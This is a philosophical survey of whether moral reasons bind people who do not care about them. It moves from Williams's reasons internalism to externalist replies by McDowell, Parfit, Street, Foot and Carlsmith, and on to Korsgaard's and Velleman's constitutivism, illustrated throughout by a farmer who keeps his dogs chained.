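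Although the limit is vague, electrodes and drugs fall outside it wherever one draws it, so the thesis isn't empty. But it is less decisive about Anders than it first appears. If he pictured a night on the chain and began to mind keeping the dogs there, an internalist with a broad idea of deliberation could say that he had always had a reason to unchain them. A stricter internalist would say that he had acquired a new concern, and with it a new reason. Williams's argument doesn't settle which of them is right.

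It also leaves open whether some reasons apply to everyone. Korsgaard pointed out that if pure practical reason can move people, then S must include their capacity to be moved by it, and Kantian reasons would be internal reasons. According to Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), Williams later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with her about this. So internalism alone doesn't show that Anders has no reason to help the dogs. One also has to show that his capacity to reason would not lead him to help them.

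### What Williams lets the critic say

On Williams's view, the neighbour can still call Anders cruel and tell him that things would be a lot nicer if he cared. At the end of his paper, Williams says that we can't always show that someone with only egoistic motives is irrational for not pursuing other ends, and that irrationality is not usually what is wrong with such people. He adds that we have reason to encourage motives such as a sense of fairness in others, for example because we have them ourselves.

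Williams objects when speakers admit that a person could not reason his way to acting but still insist that he has a reason to act. Their insistence suggests that the person is being irrational, a suggestion Williams calls "bluff". He thinks such speakers sometimes mean little more than that things would be better if the person acted. In his later account of blame, he allows that telling people they have a reason can help create the motive that would make the claim true.

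The accusation of bluff works only if saying that someone has an external reason implies that he is irrational to ignore it. John McDowell, who thinks that a person may need something like a conversion to see his reasons, denied that it does. Finlay reports that Williams then agreed it had been a mistake to pick out the word "irrational". Williams still insisted that a statement about someone's reasons should say something special about that person, and not just apply a general judgement to him. The neighbour can reply that the statement that Anders has a reason to unchain the dogs does say something special about him, because he owns them and could take the chains off this afternoon. Williams has to require that the statement be about Anders's psychology, which is the point in dispute.

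### What exactly is the argument?

In a later paper, Williams wrote that something about his view, or his way of expressing it, easily led to misunderstanding. Finlay thinks that almost everyone had misunderstood it. The usual reconstruction, in outline, goes like this:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to act only if believing it could motivate that person to act.
2. Believing it could motivate the person only if something in their S makes this possible.
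3. If the reason is external, nothing in their S makes this possible.
4. So there are no external reasons.

"Could motivate" might mean that the fact would motivate the person if they were ideally rational, or only that it would do so if they deliberated soundly from their current state of mind. S might contain only desire-like states, or every disposition to be motivated. Finlay combines these readings into four arguments and finds serious objections to each.

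| "Could motivate" means | S contains | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| would, if ideally rational | states resembling desires | An ideally rational person might have desires that this person lacks |
| would, if ideally rational | every disposition | Only someone who already rejects external reasons would think that actual dispositions limit what an ideally rational person would want |
| would, after sound deliberation | states resembling desires | A belief might motivate by itself, or deliberating might produce a new desire |
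| would, after sound deliberation | every disposition | Step 2 becomes trivial, so step 1 merely asserts the conclusion |

Finlay suggests that Williams was instead making a claim about what the word "reason" means. In 1963 Donald Davidson had argued that the reasons that justify an action are a kind of causal explanation of it. On Finlay's reading, Williams adjusted this idea to handle cases like the petrol. Calling a fact a reason for someone to act means that it explains why they would be motivated to act if they deliberated soundly. If a glass contains gin, that fact explains why a man who wants gin would drink from it if he made no mistakes, so it is a reason for him to drink.

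On Finlay's reading, Williams also thinks people must be able to discover their reasons by deliberating. To do this, they need evidence about what would move them, which they can get only from their own psychology. But an external reason holds whatever a person's psychology is like, so nothing Owen could learn about himself would support the conclusion that he has one. He might believe he has one anyway, and the belief might move him, but he would have been equally justified in believing he had an external reason to do anything else.

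This reading explains why the vagueness of deliberation didn't worry Williams. He only needed the explanation to appeal to something in the agent, and didn't have to say in advance what form it would take. The reading also doesn't commit him to the Humean theory of motivation, because S can include a disposition to be moved by beliefs.

Finlay admits that the claim about meaning is the weak point. He considers it a legitimate contender, but he suggests that a reason may explain why to act, or why acting would be good in some respect. That is closer to what the neighbour means. The dogs' pain explains why unchaining them would be good, and the neighbour knows it doesn't explain anything Anders is likely to do. If "reason" can mean this, Williams has shown at most that Anders lacks a reason in another, more psychological sense.

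### Must a reason be able to move the person who has it?

Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, doubts that the link between reasons and explanation supports internalism. Williams says that if someone has a reason, it must be possible for them to act for it, and Sobel asks what kind of possibility he means. Radical brain surgery could make a woman who has no interest in counting blades of grass want to count them, so it is possible for her to act for a reason to count them. If this kind of possibility is enough, the condition excludes almost nothing. Williams could rule out the surgery by requiring that she be moved after deliberating soundly from her actual set of motivations (her S). But that requirement is internalism itself, so it can't be an argument for internalism.

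Sobel also asks why sound deliberation should include knowing the facts but not caring about morality. Williams answered that every rational deliberator has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel points out that Williams gives no argument for this, though he demands one from people who say the same about morality. Even if every deliberator did have this interest, that wouldn't make being informed a condition of sound deliberation. If every deliberator wanted to look at great paintings, it would not follow that people deliberate soundly only in front of them. Finlay offers an answer on Williams's behalf. People talk about reasons to influence one another, and an amoralist will feel no pressure on hearing that she would do the right thing if she cared about morality, but she might feel some on hearing that she would do it if she weren't making a mistake.

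Sobel then argues that internalism is false even if reasons do depend on what people care about. He imagines a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but have no desire to try again. Someone who had tried it would recommend it to a version of herself who hadn't, so the inexperienced version seems to have a reason to try it. But learning what it is like removes the reason, and the thought of the taste itself would not motivate her before or after she tried it. Sobel calls such reasons "fragile". To allow for them, he thinks we should ask what a person's fully informed self would advise the actual person to do, rather than what it would want to do itself.

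Finlay thinks Williams would deny that the inexperienced person has this reason, because the unknown fact is too remote from anything she does. Robertson also defends the principle that people must be able to act for their reasons, by examining how to tell reasons apart and what acting for a reason involves. In Sobel's example, the reason might be that the taste is worth trying once, which a person could act on after hearing it from a friend.

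Even if Sobel's objection succeeds, it doesn't help the neighbour much, because a fully informed Anders who still cared nothing for animals would have no cause to recommend unchaining them. Sobel's own view is subjectivism, which says that a person has a reason because of something in their S. He thinks the question of what gives people reasons is more interesting than whether Williams's condition is true, and he explains the difference with groundhogs. According to American tradition, winter will last six more weeks if groundhogs return to their holes on 2 February, but nobody thinks the groundhogs make it last. Similarly, being motivated after sound deliberation could be a reliable sign that someone has a reason without being what gives them the reason. A philosopher could therefore accept Williams's condition and still deny that reasons come from what people care about.

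### What makes deliberation sound?

Lillehammer also asks whether the standards of sound deliberation depend on what the agent wants. If they do, perhaps a person deliberates soundly by following whatever principles he endorses. But someone might endorse acting only on false beliefs, which nobody could do consistently, since he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. Or perhaps deliberation is sound if it gets the person what he wants, but then someone whose mistakes in reasoning got him what he wanted would have deliberated soundly.

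Lillehammer argues that internalism is self-refuting if the standards for deliberation don't depend on what the agent wants. Everyone would then have a reason to deliberate in certain ways, whatever they wanted. Since deliberating is something people do, this would be an external reason to act.

An internalist can resist that last step. Standards of deliberation might determine what counts as a reason without giving Anders a reason to meet them, just as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal without giving anyone a reason to play. Still, Lillehammer shows that internalists rely on a standard that the agent's own concerns don't supply. Someone who believes in external reasons can fairly ask why concern for others couldn't be part of that standard.

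His example of a bad deliberator, a man who can't imagine how his actions affect other people, makes this more pressing. No reasoning the man is capable of would change that, though therapy might. An internalist can say that the man has a reason to behave differently because he would want to if he could imagine those effects. But the more abilities the internalist assumes he has, the less his reasons depend on what he cares about now.

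### Thinking from a motive and thinking about it

Queloz (2024) argues in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that, given what Williams wrote later, he can't have meant internalism as a test for people to use when deciding what to do. Such a test would be open to the objection that people who help a suffering animal usually think about the animal, not about their own desires. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration would misunderstand that belief if he thought its force depended on his happening to want equality. Williams himself criticised people who act generously because they are preoccupied with their own generosity, which he called moral self-indulgence. In 2001 he explained that the relevant disposition in a person's motivational set (S) just is the disposition to think "that is a reason for me" and to act on the thought. Queloz compares such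 dispositions to eyes, which people need in order to see but which don't appear in their field of vision.

On Queloz's reading, internalism belongs to what Williams called the ethnographic stance, in which an observer enters imaginatively into other people's reasons without adopting them. Such an observer could say that the dogs' pain is a reason for the neighbour and not for Anders because the two care about different things. The observer could also respect Anders as someone with different motives, without having to treat him as confused.

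People can take the same stance towards themselves, which may be unsettling. Someone who comes to see her honesty as one of many dispositions she might have had could find it harder to be honest when being honest puts her at a disadvantage. Queloz thinks Williams found a partial answer in his later books, where he explained how valuing truth for its own sake serves other things people care about. That explanation could strengthen the confidence of people who care about those things, but not of someone who doesn't.

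Queloz's reading answers the objection that internalists misdescribe moral thinking, but it doesn't give a new argument for internalism. Someone who believes in external reasons can agree that the neighbour's thoughts express a motive that Anders lacks, and still hold that the dogs' pain is a reason for Anders too.

### An argument from reasons for belief

Brunero finds Williams's argument somewhat unclear, and says that few of the philosophers who claim to understand it are convinced. He examines several newer arguments for internalism, including one by Julia Markovits that compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. Markovits holds that, apart from what the senses tell us, what we have reason to believe depends only on what we already believe and standards of good reasoning. She argues by analogy that what we have reason to do depends only on what we already want and the same kind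 of standards.

Brunero replies with the case of a doctor whose patient has an extremely rare allergy to a drug. If the doctor was thorough and had no evidence of the allergy, it seems odd to say that she had a reason to believe the drug would do harm, and nobody would blame her for prescribing it. But people would blame her if she knew about the allergy and prescribed the drug anyway because she didn't care. Brunero concludes that the main motive for tying reasons for belief to what a person already believes does not carry over to desires. An internalist could answer that we can blame the doctor without saying she had a reason to act differently, much as Williams was willing to call people cruel without saying they had a reason to be kind.

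## Can a reason apply to someone whom no argument would move?

Reasons externalists think Anders has a reason to unchain his dogs even if no sound reasoning would bring him to do it. They often argue from examples of people much worse than Anders. Russ Shafer-Landau imagines an experienced torturer who works for an authoritarian government and loves breaking his victims. As he is about to apply the electrodes, he pauses to consider whether he should. He sees that doing so will get him what he most wants and frustrate none of his desires, so he goes ahead. Most people would say that he had a reason to stop.

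A follower of Williams might not share that judgement, or might think it shows only what is useful to say about torturers. Sinclair (2017), in *Reasons Internalism and the Function of Normative Reasons*, thinks the judgement has support beyond intuition. People use reasons to criticise what someone wants, including what that person would still want after careful thought, and they couldn't do this if reasons always followed from those wants. But Sinclair finds it just as plausible that reasons are for reasoning with, and it is then hard to see what purpose the torturer's reason to stop would serve if nothing could ever bring him to act on it.

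### Conversion

Williams thought that an external reason would have to be one that anybody could come to act on by deliberating correctly, whatever they cared about beforehand. In *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, Cohon (1986) objects that Williams assumed without argument that only something in a person's motivational set can explain what the person does on purpose. A man who is going to a restaurant tomorrow may deliberately pack a lunch tonight out of habit, although it serves nothing he wants. But acting out of habit isn't acting for a reason, so externalists still need to explain how someone could come to act on an external reason. Cohon accepts that Williams identified the main difficulty for them.

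In *Might there be external reasons?*, John McDowell (1995) agrees with Williams that someone who comes to believe in an external reason must do so by coming to see the matter correctly, but denies that this must happen through deliberation. People normally learn to recognise ethical reasons through their upbringing, which trains their feelings and attention as well as their opinions. An adult who missed this training may care about nothing that an argument could appeal to, and changing him may take something like a conversion. If he then sees the matter correctly, the reason he now recognises already applied to him before he changed.

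Suppose Anders breaks his hip and lies outside for a night before anyone finds him. When he comes home from hospital, he can't bear the sight of the chain. Suppose too that he had no buried sympathy that the experience could have brought out. McDowell could say that Anders has noticed what his neighbour noticed years ago, though he didn't reason his way to it.

Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, tries to define this kind of change. A conversion gives someone a new way of thinking, and with it judgements that he could neither see to be true nor reach by reasoning from his old one. In one of Faulkner's examples, from *The Brothers Karamazov*, a lieutenant-colonel repeatedly lends army money to a merchant, Trifonov, who returns it with interest until he learns that the officer is losing his command. Trifonov then denies having received anything. If the officer had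 trusted Trifonov as a friend, the officer would think that Trifonov had a reason to repay him whether or not it was profitable. Trifonov may know what friends expect of each other and still treat it as something to weigh against his profit. On McDowell's view, someone who properly appreciated the demands of friendship wouldn't weigh them against profit, and Trifonov can't reach that outlook by reasoning from his interests.

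But people can also convert to vicious causes. A man who joins a murderous sect may feel that he is seeing clearly for the first time. McDowell can reply that what matters is whether the person now sees correctly, however the change came about. But deciding that takes ethical judgement, which the unconverted Anders lacks. McDowell may still be right, since a piano can be out of tune even if a tone-deaf man can't hear it. Still, an electronic tuner could convince the tone-deaf man, and nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting cruelty.

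Williams also objected that if reasons depend on how a virtuous person would see things, we might expect everyone to have reason to do what a virtuous person would do, but a sensible adult takes account of the ways in which he falls short of virtue. Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, discusses an example of Elijah Millgram's that helps to explain this. Archie is so insensitive that he would upset the mourners at a funeral, so he has a reason to stay away that a more sensitive man would not have. McDowell could accept this and say that a virtuous adviser would tell Archie to stay at home.

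Archie's reason is fragile, like the ones Sobel describes, because it would disappear if he became sensitive enough to see it. Even so, many externalists, including McDowell, accept that people must be able to act for the reasons they have. Whether Anders meets this condition depends on what "able" means. He can't act for the dogs' sake as he is now, but he could after a conversion.

### Reasons that don't rest on desire

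Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon both treat the idea of something's counting in favour of an act as too basic to define in other terms. Neither explains reasons by what anyone, however virtuous, would be motivated to do. In *Reasons and motivation* (1997), Parfit says that we should regard all reasons as external.

They think that even ordinary practical reasons don't come from desires. Scanlon describes being drawn to advertisements for new computers while believing that a new one would do nothing for him. He doesn't think this urge gives him any reason to buy one. When people do have a reason to get what they want, they can usually point to something good about it, such as the time it would save them.

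Matters of taste are harder to explain in this way. If one person should order the coffee ice cream and another the vanilla, the obvious explanation is that they want different things. Scanlon and Parfit appeal instead to the pleasure each would get. Sobel argues in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) that neither account works and that desire is still the only plausible explanation. One difficulty is that a flavour may count as pleasant only because the person likes it, and liking seems very similar to desire. Parfit distinguishes liking or disliking a sensation while having it from wanting or not wanting to have it later.

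This distinction matters for Parfit's best-known argument against subjectivism, the view that people's reasons come from what they care about. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines a man who doesn't care about future agony. The man knows what agony is like and has thought about it carefully, and avoiding it would serve none of his present desires. In T. R. Edward's account of the argument, Parfit claims that this man has a reason to avoid future agony and that subjectivism entails that he has none. If both claims are true, subjectivism is false.

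A subjectivist can question the second claim. During the agony, the man will desperately want it to stop, and a subjectivist could say that this future desire gives him a reason now. But then he would have a reason that nothing in his present motivations supports. The subjectivist would also have to explain why the man's own future desires can give him reasons he doesn't care about, when the desires of others, such as the desire of Anders's dogs to be warm, can't. The subjectivist can answer that the future desires will belong to the same person, though it isn't obvious why that should matter to someone indifferent to his own future.

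Parfit (1984) had already described a stranger case in *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one who suffers, so no false belief explains his choice. Parfit thinks he is irrational, because the fact that the agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

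In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this imaginary man with real people who put off an ordeal even though they know waiting will make it worse. He said the extra pain is a reason not to wait, and that delay alone is no reason to wait, because later pain hurts just as much and is felt by the same person. If he is right, people can go against their reasons in everyday life without having a false belief.

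### Could someone be coherent and still mistaken?

Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that a fully coherent person like this would be extremely strange but need not be making any mistake. She thinks we feel sure he is irrational because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. According to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street points out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, he will be at war with himself.

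Suppose that on Monday he books the painful operation for Tuesday. He knows that by Tuesday morning he will do anything to get out of it, so he pays a nonrefundable deposit and asks a strong friend to take him to the hospital. After midnight he tries to escape from the friend. If this happened every week, he would seem less like a man with a silly preference and more like two people with opposing aims who share a body. If he instead remained indifferent when Tuesday came, it would be unclear whether he was in agony at all.

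Street takes the same approach to Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. The Roman emperor presumably wanted other things too, such as safety and admiration, and an adviser could have appealed to those. Gibbard's Caligula, like the agent that values only paperclips, has no such desires. Street accepts that he would have most reason to torture people. She thinks this sounds less shocking once we realise how unlike any human being he would be, and other people would still have every reason to stop him.

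Street is right that these cases are hard to imagine properly. People who picture Caligula probably give him some ordinary human concerns without noticing, and then judge that he is ignoring them. But his strangeness doesn't show that he isn't mistaken. Someone with perfectly coherent astrological beliefs would also be strange and still be wrong about the planets. Shafer-Landau's torturer is much less strange than Caligula, and many people remain confident that he has a reason to stop. Parfit relies on judgements that Street doesn't share, so his examples don't refute her. They will convince people who are more certain that agony matters than they are of any theory of reasons.

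Gibbard offers a different way to condemn Caligula. He thinks that when we say what someone ought to do, we express a plan for what to do in that person's situation, including having that person's desires. So someone who plans not to torture anybody, even if he turns out to have Caligula's desires, can say that Caligula ought not to torture people without having to think that Caligula has missed some fact.

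### Etiquette

Suppose that people's reasons depend on their desires, and that an act is wrong for someone only if that person has a reason not to do it. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hitler's orders for genocide were wrong only if he had some desire that refraining would have served. Externalists avoid this conclusion by denying that reasons depend on desires. In 1972 Philippa Foot avoided it by denying that people always have a reason not to do what is wrong.

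Foot compared morality with etiquette. Under one rule of etiquette, people should answer an invitation written in the third person with a reply in the third person. Suppose a man thinks this is nonsense and doesn't care whom he offends. The rule still applies to him, and nobody who knows it would take back the claim that he should reply in the third person. But it would be odd to conclude that he therefore has a reason to do so. So a rule can apply to someone regardless of what he wants without giving him a reason to follow it.

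Foot thought morality might be similar. Anders's neighbour can still say the chain is wrong after learning that Anders doesn't care, but this alone doesn't show that Anders has a reason to remove it. Most people feel that morality binds them in a way that etiquette doesn't. Foot suspected that this feeling comes from how strictly people teach morality. She preferred to think of people who fight for justice as volunteers, who don't need to believe everyone else has a reason to join them. She later gave up this view of reasons.

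Her comparison is a good warning against moving too quickly from "the rule applies to him" to "he has a reason". It doesn't refute the externalists, though, because they needn't appeal to a rule. The form of a reply ultimately matters because of custom and other people's feelings, but the neighbour can explain why the chain matters by pointing to the dogs' pain, which would be there even if nobody had made a rule about it. Externalists think that the pain itself gives Anders a reason.

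### What if you ought to make helium?

If reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about, they might turn out to be unrelated to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether it could be true that you should maximise the amount of helium in the universe, even if making helium still didn't appeal to you once you understood everything about helium and about what you should do. Because you would already understand everything about helium, the reason to make it couldn't be some benefit that nobody had discovered.

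Suppose you learned that you should make helium. You might start making it out of duty, but you would never see why it was worth making. Carlsmith calls this being alienated from what you should do. Someone who discovers that kindness matters more than money may have to give up a great deal, but can come to see what was good about the change. With helium, there would be nothing further to see, so it would be unclear why a truth about what you should do ought to matter to you more than the melting point of lead.

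Carlsmith compares this kind of externalism with two other views. The first, which closely resembles universalist moral internalism, leaves nobody alienated but conflicts with the Humean view that facts move people only by engaging something they already care about. On the second, what people should do depends on what they would care about if they understood everything. This also rules out alienation, but it implies that an agent that would still care only about paperclips after full reflection should make paperclips, even if that required killing people.

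Chappell defends externalism in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021). He argues that basic truths about what matters couldn't have been different, so there is no real possibility that helium is the highest good. At most, helium might matter "for all we know", and he thinks we know that it doesn't. He considers it better to explain this by saying that people's well-being matters and helium doesn't than by saying that we would never care about helium. His reason is that a fool might want only helium even after ideal reflection, and we should still be able to say that the fool was wrong.

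Chappell also wants to allow that a person's ideal self could be slightly wrong about what matters. For example, he takes seriously the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, although he is nearly certain that he wouldn't accept this view even after ideal reflection. If the view were true, his ideal self would be mistaken. A theory that identifies what people should do with what their ideal selves would want rules out such mistakes.

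His reply works only if people can know what matters, and Street has argued elsewhere that externalists can't easily explain how they could. Evolution shaped human concerns by favouring those that helped people to survive and have children. If truths about what matters don't depend on those concerns, a match between the two would be a remarkable coincidence. Externalists have answers to this, but unless one of them works, Chappell's confidence about helium might only reflect that humans evolved to care about people and not about gases.

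Even if the reply succeeds, it removes the worry only for people whose concerns are roughly right. Chappell accepts that others may be alienated from what they should do. Anders could understand perfectly that the dogs' pain counts against the chain, yet care no more about that than we do about helium. Externalists can say that the fault is in his motivations, not in the reason.

### Reasons for emotion

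Blackman (2018), in *Reasons for emotion and moral motivation*, uses people's reasons for their emotions to argue that there are external reasons. People often say that someone has a reason to be afraid, grateful or angry. Blackman argues that it is implausible to make such reasons depend on a person's motivations. He also argues that if they don't depend on motivations, then all rational agents have reasons to be morally motivated.

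Compassion shows how the argument might apply to Anders. The dogs' suffering seems to be a reason for compassion, and it would be odd to say that it stops being one for anyone callous enough. People who feel compassion are usually moved to help. So if Anders has a reason to feel compassion for the dogs, he seems to have a reason to be in a state that would move him to unchain them.

Blackman concludes only that every rational agent has reasons to be morally motivated, not that every rational agent will be. Anders could have such reasons and never respond to them. Someone who rejects the conclusion can look for a new defence of the view that reasons for emotion depend on motivation, or can deny that there are reasons for emotions at all. Barry Maguire takes the second option in *There Are No Reasons for Affective Attitudes*. He thinks that emotions can fit or fail to fit their objects, but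 that this differs from having reasons for them. On his view, compassion could be the fitting response to the dogs without Anders having any reason to feel it. An internalist could also accept reasons for emotion but insist that reasons for action work differently, since nobody can decide to feel compassion the way Anders can decide to build a fence.

### What "binding" amounts to

These philosophers can agree about everything that Anders will do and feel, and still disagree about whether the neighbour's argument binds him.

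| View | Is Anders bound to unchain the dogs? |
|---|---|
| Williams | Only if sound deliberation from what he already cares about could move him to do it |
| Street | Only if it follows from his own values, once they are coherent |
| Foot in 1972 | The moral rule applies to him, but he may have no reason to follow it |
| Gibbard | Yes, according to anyone who plans to unchain the dogs if ever in his place |
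| McDowell | Yes, because he would see the reason if he saw the matter correctly, though it may take a conversion |
| Parfit and Scanlon | Yes, because the dogs' pain counts in favour of it, whatever could move him |

Sinclair proposes another account, on which part of the purpose of telling someone that he has a reason is to create a motivation in him through discussion. That fits the idea that reasons are for reasoning with. The account also lets speakers criticise motives that would survive sound deliberation, because a statement can have this purpose even when it is bound to fail, much as a "keep out" sign has a purpose even when the trespasser can't read. So the neighbour could sensibly tell Anders that he has a reason to unchain the dogs while expecting him to do nothing. But people also make false statements for good purposes, so knowing the purpose of the neighbour's statement doesn't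 settle whether it is true.

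## Does being a rational agent already commit one to morality?

The neighbour has been trying to give Anders a motive he seems to lack. Followers of Kant have often looked instead for something Anders is already committed to simply because he acts and thinks about what to do, and tried to show that concern for others follows from it. If they succeeded, the neighbour could tell Anders that leaving the dogs on the chain goes against something he accepts whenever he makes a decision, and wouldn't have to supply a motive from outside.

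Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Constitutivists often compare agency with chess. Someone who moves a rook diagonally whenever he likes isn't playing chess at all. But the rules of chess bind only people who are playing, and anyone can stop. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that constitutivists must therefore derive norms of rationality or morality from the nature of agency and also show that people can't opt out of agency as they can opt out of chess.

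### What being unmoved can prove

Hume and Williams both drew conclusions about reason from claims about what can move people to act. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, holds that no such argument works by itself. She distinguishes content scepticism, the doubt that reason alone can tell people what to do, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason alone can move anyone to do it. She argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism.

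Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, sets out Korsgaard's argument before criticising it. Korsgaard agrees with Humeans that reasons must be able to move people, but she says they "must be capable of motivating rational persons", and people aren't always rational. Rage, grief or illness can interfere. So if a consideration doesn't move someone, that alone doesn't show whether it is no reason for him or he is failing to respond to a reason he has.

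Such failures can happen even when someone only has to take the means to an end. Suppose Anders wants a new barn roof before the snow comes. He knows he must order the tiles by Friday, and he can easily afford them. Friday passes and he hasn't ordered them, although he still wants the roof and wanted nothing more. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality". Hume would have to say that Anders didn't really want the roof, or that he wanted something else more. Korsgaard thinks Hume has overlooked the possibility of a creature that works out causes and effects perfectly, and so knows how to get what it wants, but is never moved by that knowledge. Being moved by it is a further part of being rational.

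If reason did require people to take suffering into account, Anders's indifference to the dogs would be a fault in him, like his failure to order the tiles, and not evidence against the requirement. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, thinks Williams was therefore wrong to count Korsgaard's Kantian reasons as internal. If Anders lost the capacity to respond to them, Korsgaard could say that he still had those reasons but had become irrational.

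But her conclusion is only conditional. She hasn't shown that reason requires concern for suffering, and she says that such a requirement would need an "ultimate justification". Velleman expects this to be very hard to provide. It doesn't help to say that a rational agent does whatever reasons support, because that leaves open what the reasons are. Velleman compares it to asking someone to hunt for "the quarry" without saying what the quarry is.

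Russell believes that a doubt about motivation would remain even if someone provided the justification. Korsgaard can explain why a reason fails to move someone, for example because he is grieving. When a reason does move someone, she says only that the person is rational. Russell compares this with fire. Dampness may explain why something didn't catch, but we can also ask how flames make things burn at all. Korsgaard replies that nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person believes the conclusion of a good argument. Russell finds the comparison with belief weak, because reasons for action, unlike reasons for belief, have to set a body in motion.

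His question is fair, but Humeans face a version of it too. The creature that never acts on its causal knowledge has both desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. A further desire to take the means to its ends wouldn't help, because the creature would also need to be moved to take the means to satisfying that desire, much as in Lewis Carroll's regress about logic. So Humeans must treat some responsiveness to reasons as basic. Kantians want to treat more of it as basic, and whether they are entitled to again depends on what reason requires.

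### From one's own ends to one's humanity

Korsgaard tried to answer that question in a later series of lectures. She starts from the fact that human beings can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it, whereas other animals, as she describes them, simply act on their desires. In outline, her argument goes like this:

1. Someone who can step back from a desire has to decide whether it is a reason to act.
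2. To decide this, she needs a conception of herself under which she finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. She can question any particular identity, such as being a teacher or a Lutheran, but she can't do without one altogether, because she would then have no reasons and couldn't act.
4. She needs an identity because she is human, meaning a creature that reflects and needs reasons. So if she treats her particular identities as sources of reasons, she must treat her own humanity as valuable.
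5. Other people are human in the same sense, so she must treat their humanity as valuable too.

Anders might refuse to sell his farm because he is the fourth in his family to work it. If asked why that matters, he may say that a man has to belong somewhere. He is then appealing to a human need, not just to his family's history. Korsgaard makes a similar point about philosophers who say that people must live by the ties of their own communities. These philosophers are making a claim about everyone, so they already treat a universal human need as a source of reasons.

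Critics have attacked the argument's claim about valuing our own humanity, which comes before its claim about other people. Someone who loves watching birds needs his eyes but doesn't have to value them for their own sake, and perhaps he can regard his capacity to choose in the same way. Baehr (2003), in *Korsgaard on the Foundations of Moral Obligation*, argues that the sense in which we must value our own humanity is too weak to support a robust account of moral obligation.

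The fourth step also assumes that things matter because people endorse them. Parfit and Scanlon would deny this, and say that our humanity lets us recognise what matters but isn't the source of it. Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, finds it suspiciously convenient that creatures who can't act without reasons should find them all around. "If reasons did not exist, we would have to invent them," she writes, and she thinks we do invent them. A realist can reply that creatures who can't live without food also find food around them. But there is a good explanation of why animals can eat what grows near them, and realists need a similar explanation for reasons. FitzPatrick (2005), in *The practical turn in ethical theory*, develops a realist response to Korsgaard. Unless Korsgaard can defeat realism, her opponents can reject the fourth step.

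### From one's own humanity to everyone's

Suppose Anders agrees that his own humanity matters and gives him reasons. To be consistent, he must agree that his neighbour's humanity gives his neighbour reasons. It doesn't follow that his neighbour's humanity gives Anders any reasons. Similarly, each player in a chess game has a reason to win but no reason to help the other win.

In their *Introduction* to a collection on practical reason, Cullity and Gaut (1997) describe a rational egoist who judges that all agents have reason to promote their own interests, but prefers that others not do so. His position is consistent. Kant thinks that, besides judging reasons consistently, a rational agent must be able to will that everyone in the same circumstances act as that agent does. The egoist can't will this, but he will ask why rationality requires him to.

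Korsgaard accepts that consistency doesn't force people to share one another's reasons, but she argues that reasons were never private. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate, because nothing would count as using one of its words wrongly. She thinks reasons are public in the same way. It is almost impossible to hear words in a language you know as mere noise, and she finds it almost as hard to give no weight to what other people ask. If someone calls your name, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring them and will probably feel like offering an excuse.

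She then borrows an argument from Nagel. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it, not just dislike it, and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. You would think they had this reason because you are a person, not because of anything special about you. But the stranger is also a person, so you have a reason to stop. Korsgaard believes that anyone who understands the stranger's question has already accepted that they and the stranger are both persons.

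Korsgaard's comparison with language proves less than she needs. If Wittgenstein is right, other people must be able to understand our reasons, but a swindler may understand his victims' reasons extremely well and use them to take their money. As Korsgaard anticipates, egoists can also accept that people find it hard to ignore one another and call this merely a fact about human psychology. The argument from resentment is more persuasive, because most people think that others have reason to treat them decently. But it doesn't work against someone who would scream and struggle under torture without thinking that the torturer had any reason to stop.

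Korsgaard needs a further argument for Anders in any case, because his dogs don't reflect on their desires and so lack humanity in her sense. She thinks we have obligations to other animals too. In her view, pain is an animal's perception that it has a reason to change its condition, and Anders, an animal himself, objects to his own pain. But to show that he has obligations to the dogs, she has to move from his pain giving him reasons to their pain giving him reasons, which is the same disputed step.

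### An aim that every action has

Velleman looks for the commitment to morality in what makes something an action, and he begins with belief. People can treat a claim as true for various purposes, such as assuming it to see what follows or imagining it for pleasure. Velleman thinks they believe it only if they accept it with the aim of getting the truth right. This aim, which may belong to a person's cognitive faculties and not to any conscious plan, is why evidence can change what people believe. If someone's acceptance of a claim had nothing to do with whether it was true, he would be fantasising, or doing something else that doesn't count even as irrational belief.

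Velleman makes a similar point about chess. An adult may want to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old, but he still has to play the game, and while he is playing he has reasons for and against sacrificing a pawn. If he starts moving the pieces aimlessly, he has stopped playing, so those reasons no longer apply to him and he isn't irrational to ignore them.

To find the aim of action, Velleman compares two ways of catching a glass. In the first, a child knocks it off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you realise what is happening. Your hand's movement had a goal, but you didn't direct it. In the second, an older child holds up the glass and calls, "Here, catch!", and you make the same movement under conscious control. Velleman thinks you have a standing inclination to be in conscious control of what you do. This inclination holds you back until you have accepted that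 you are going to put out your hand, and then it strengthens your other motives for doing so. Velleman calls this control autonomy, and suggests that considerations count as reasons for acting because of how they bear on it.

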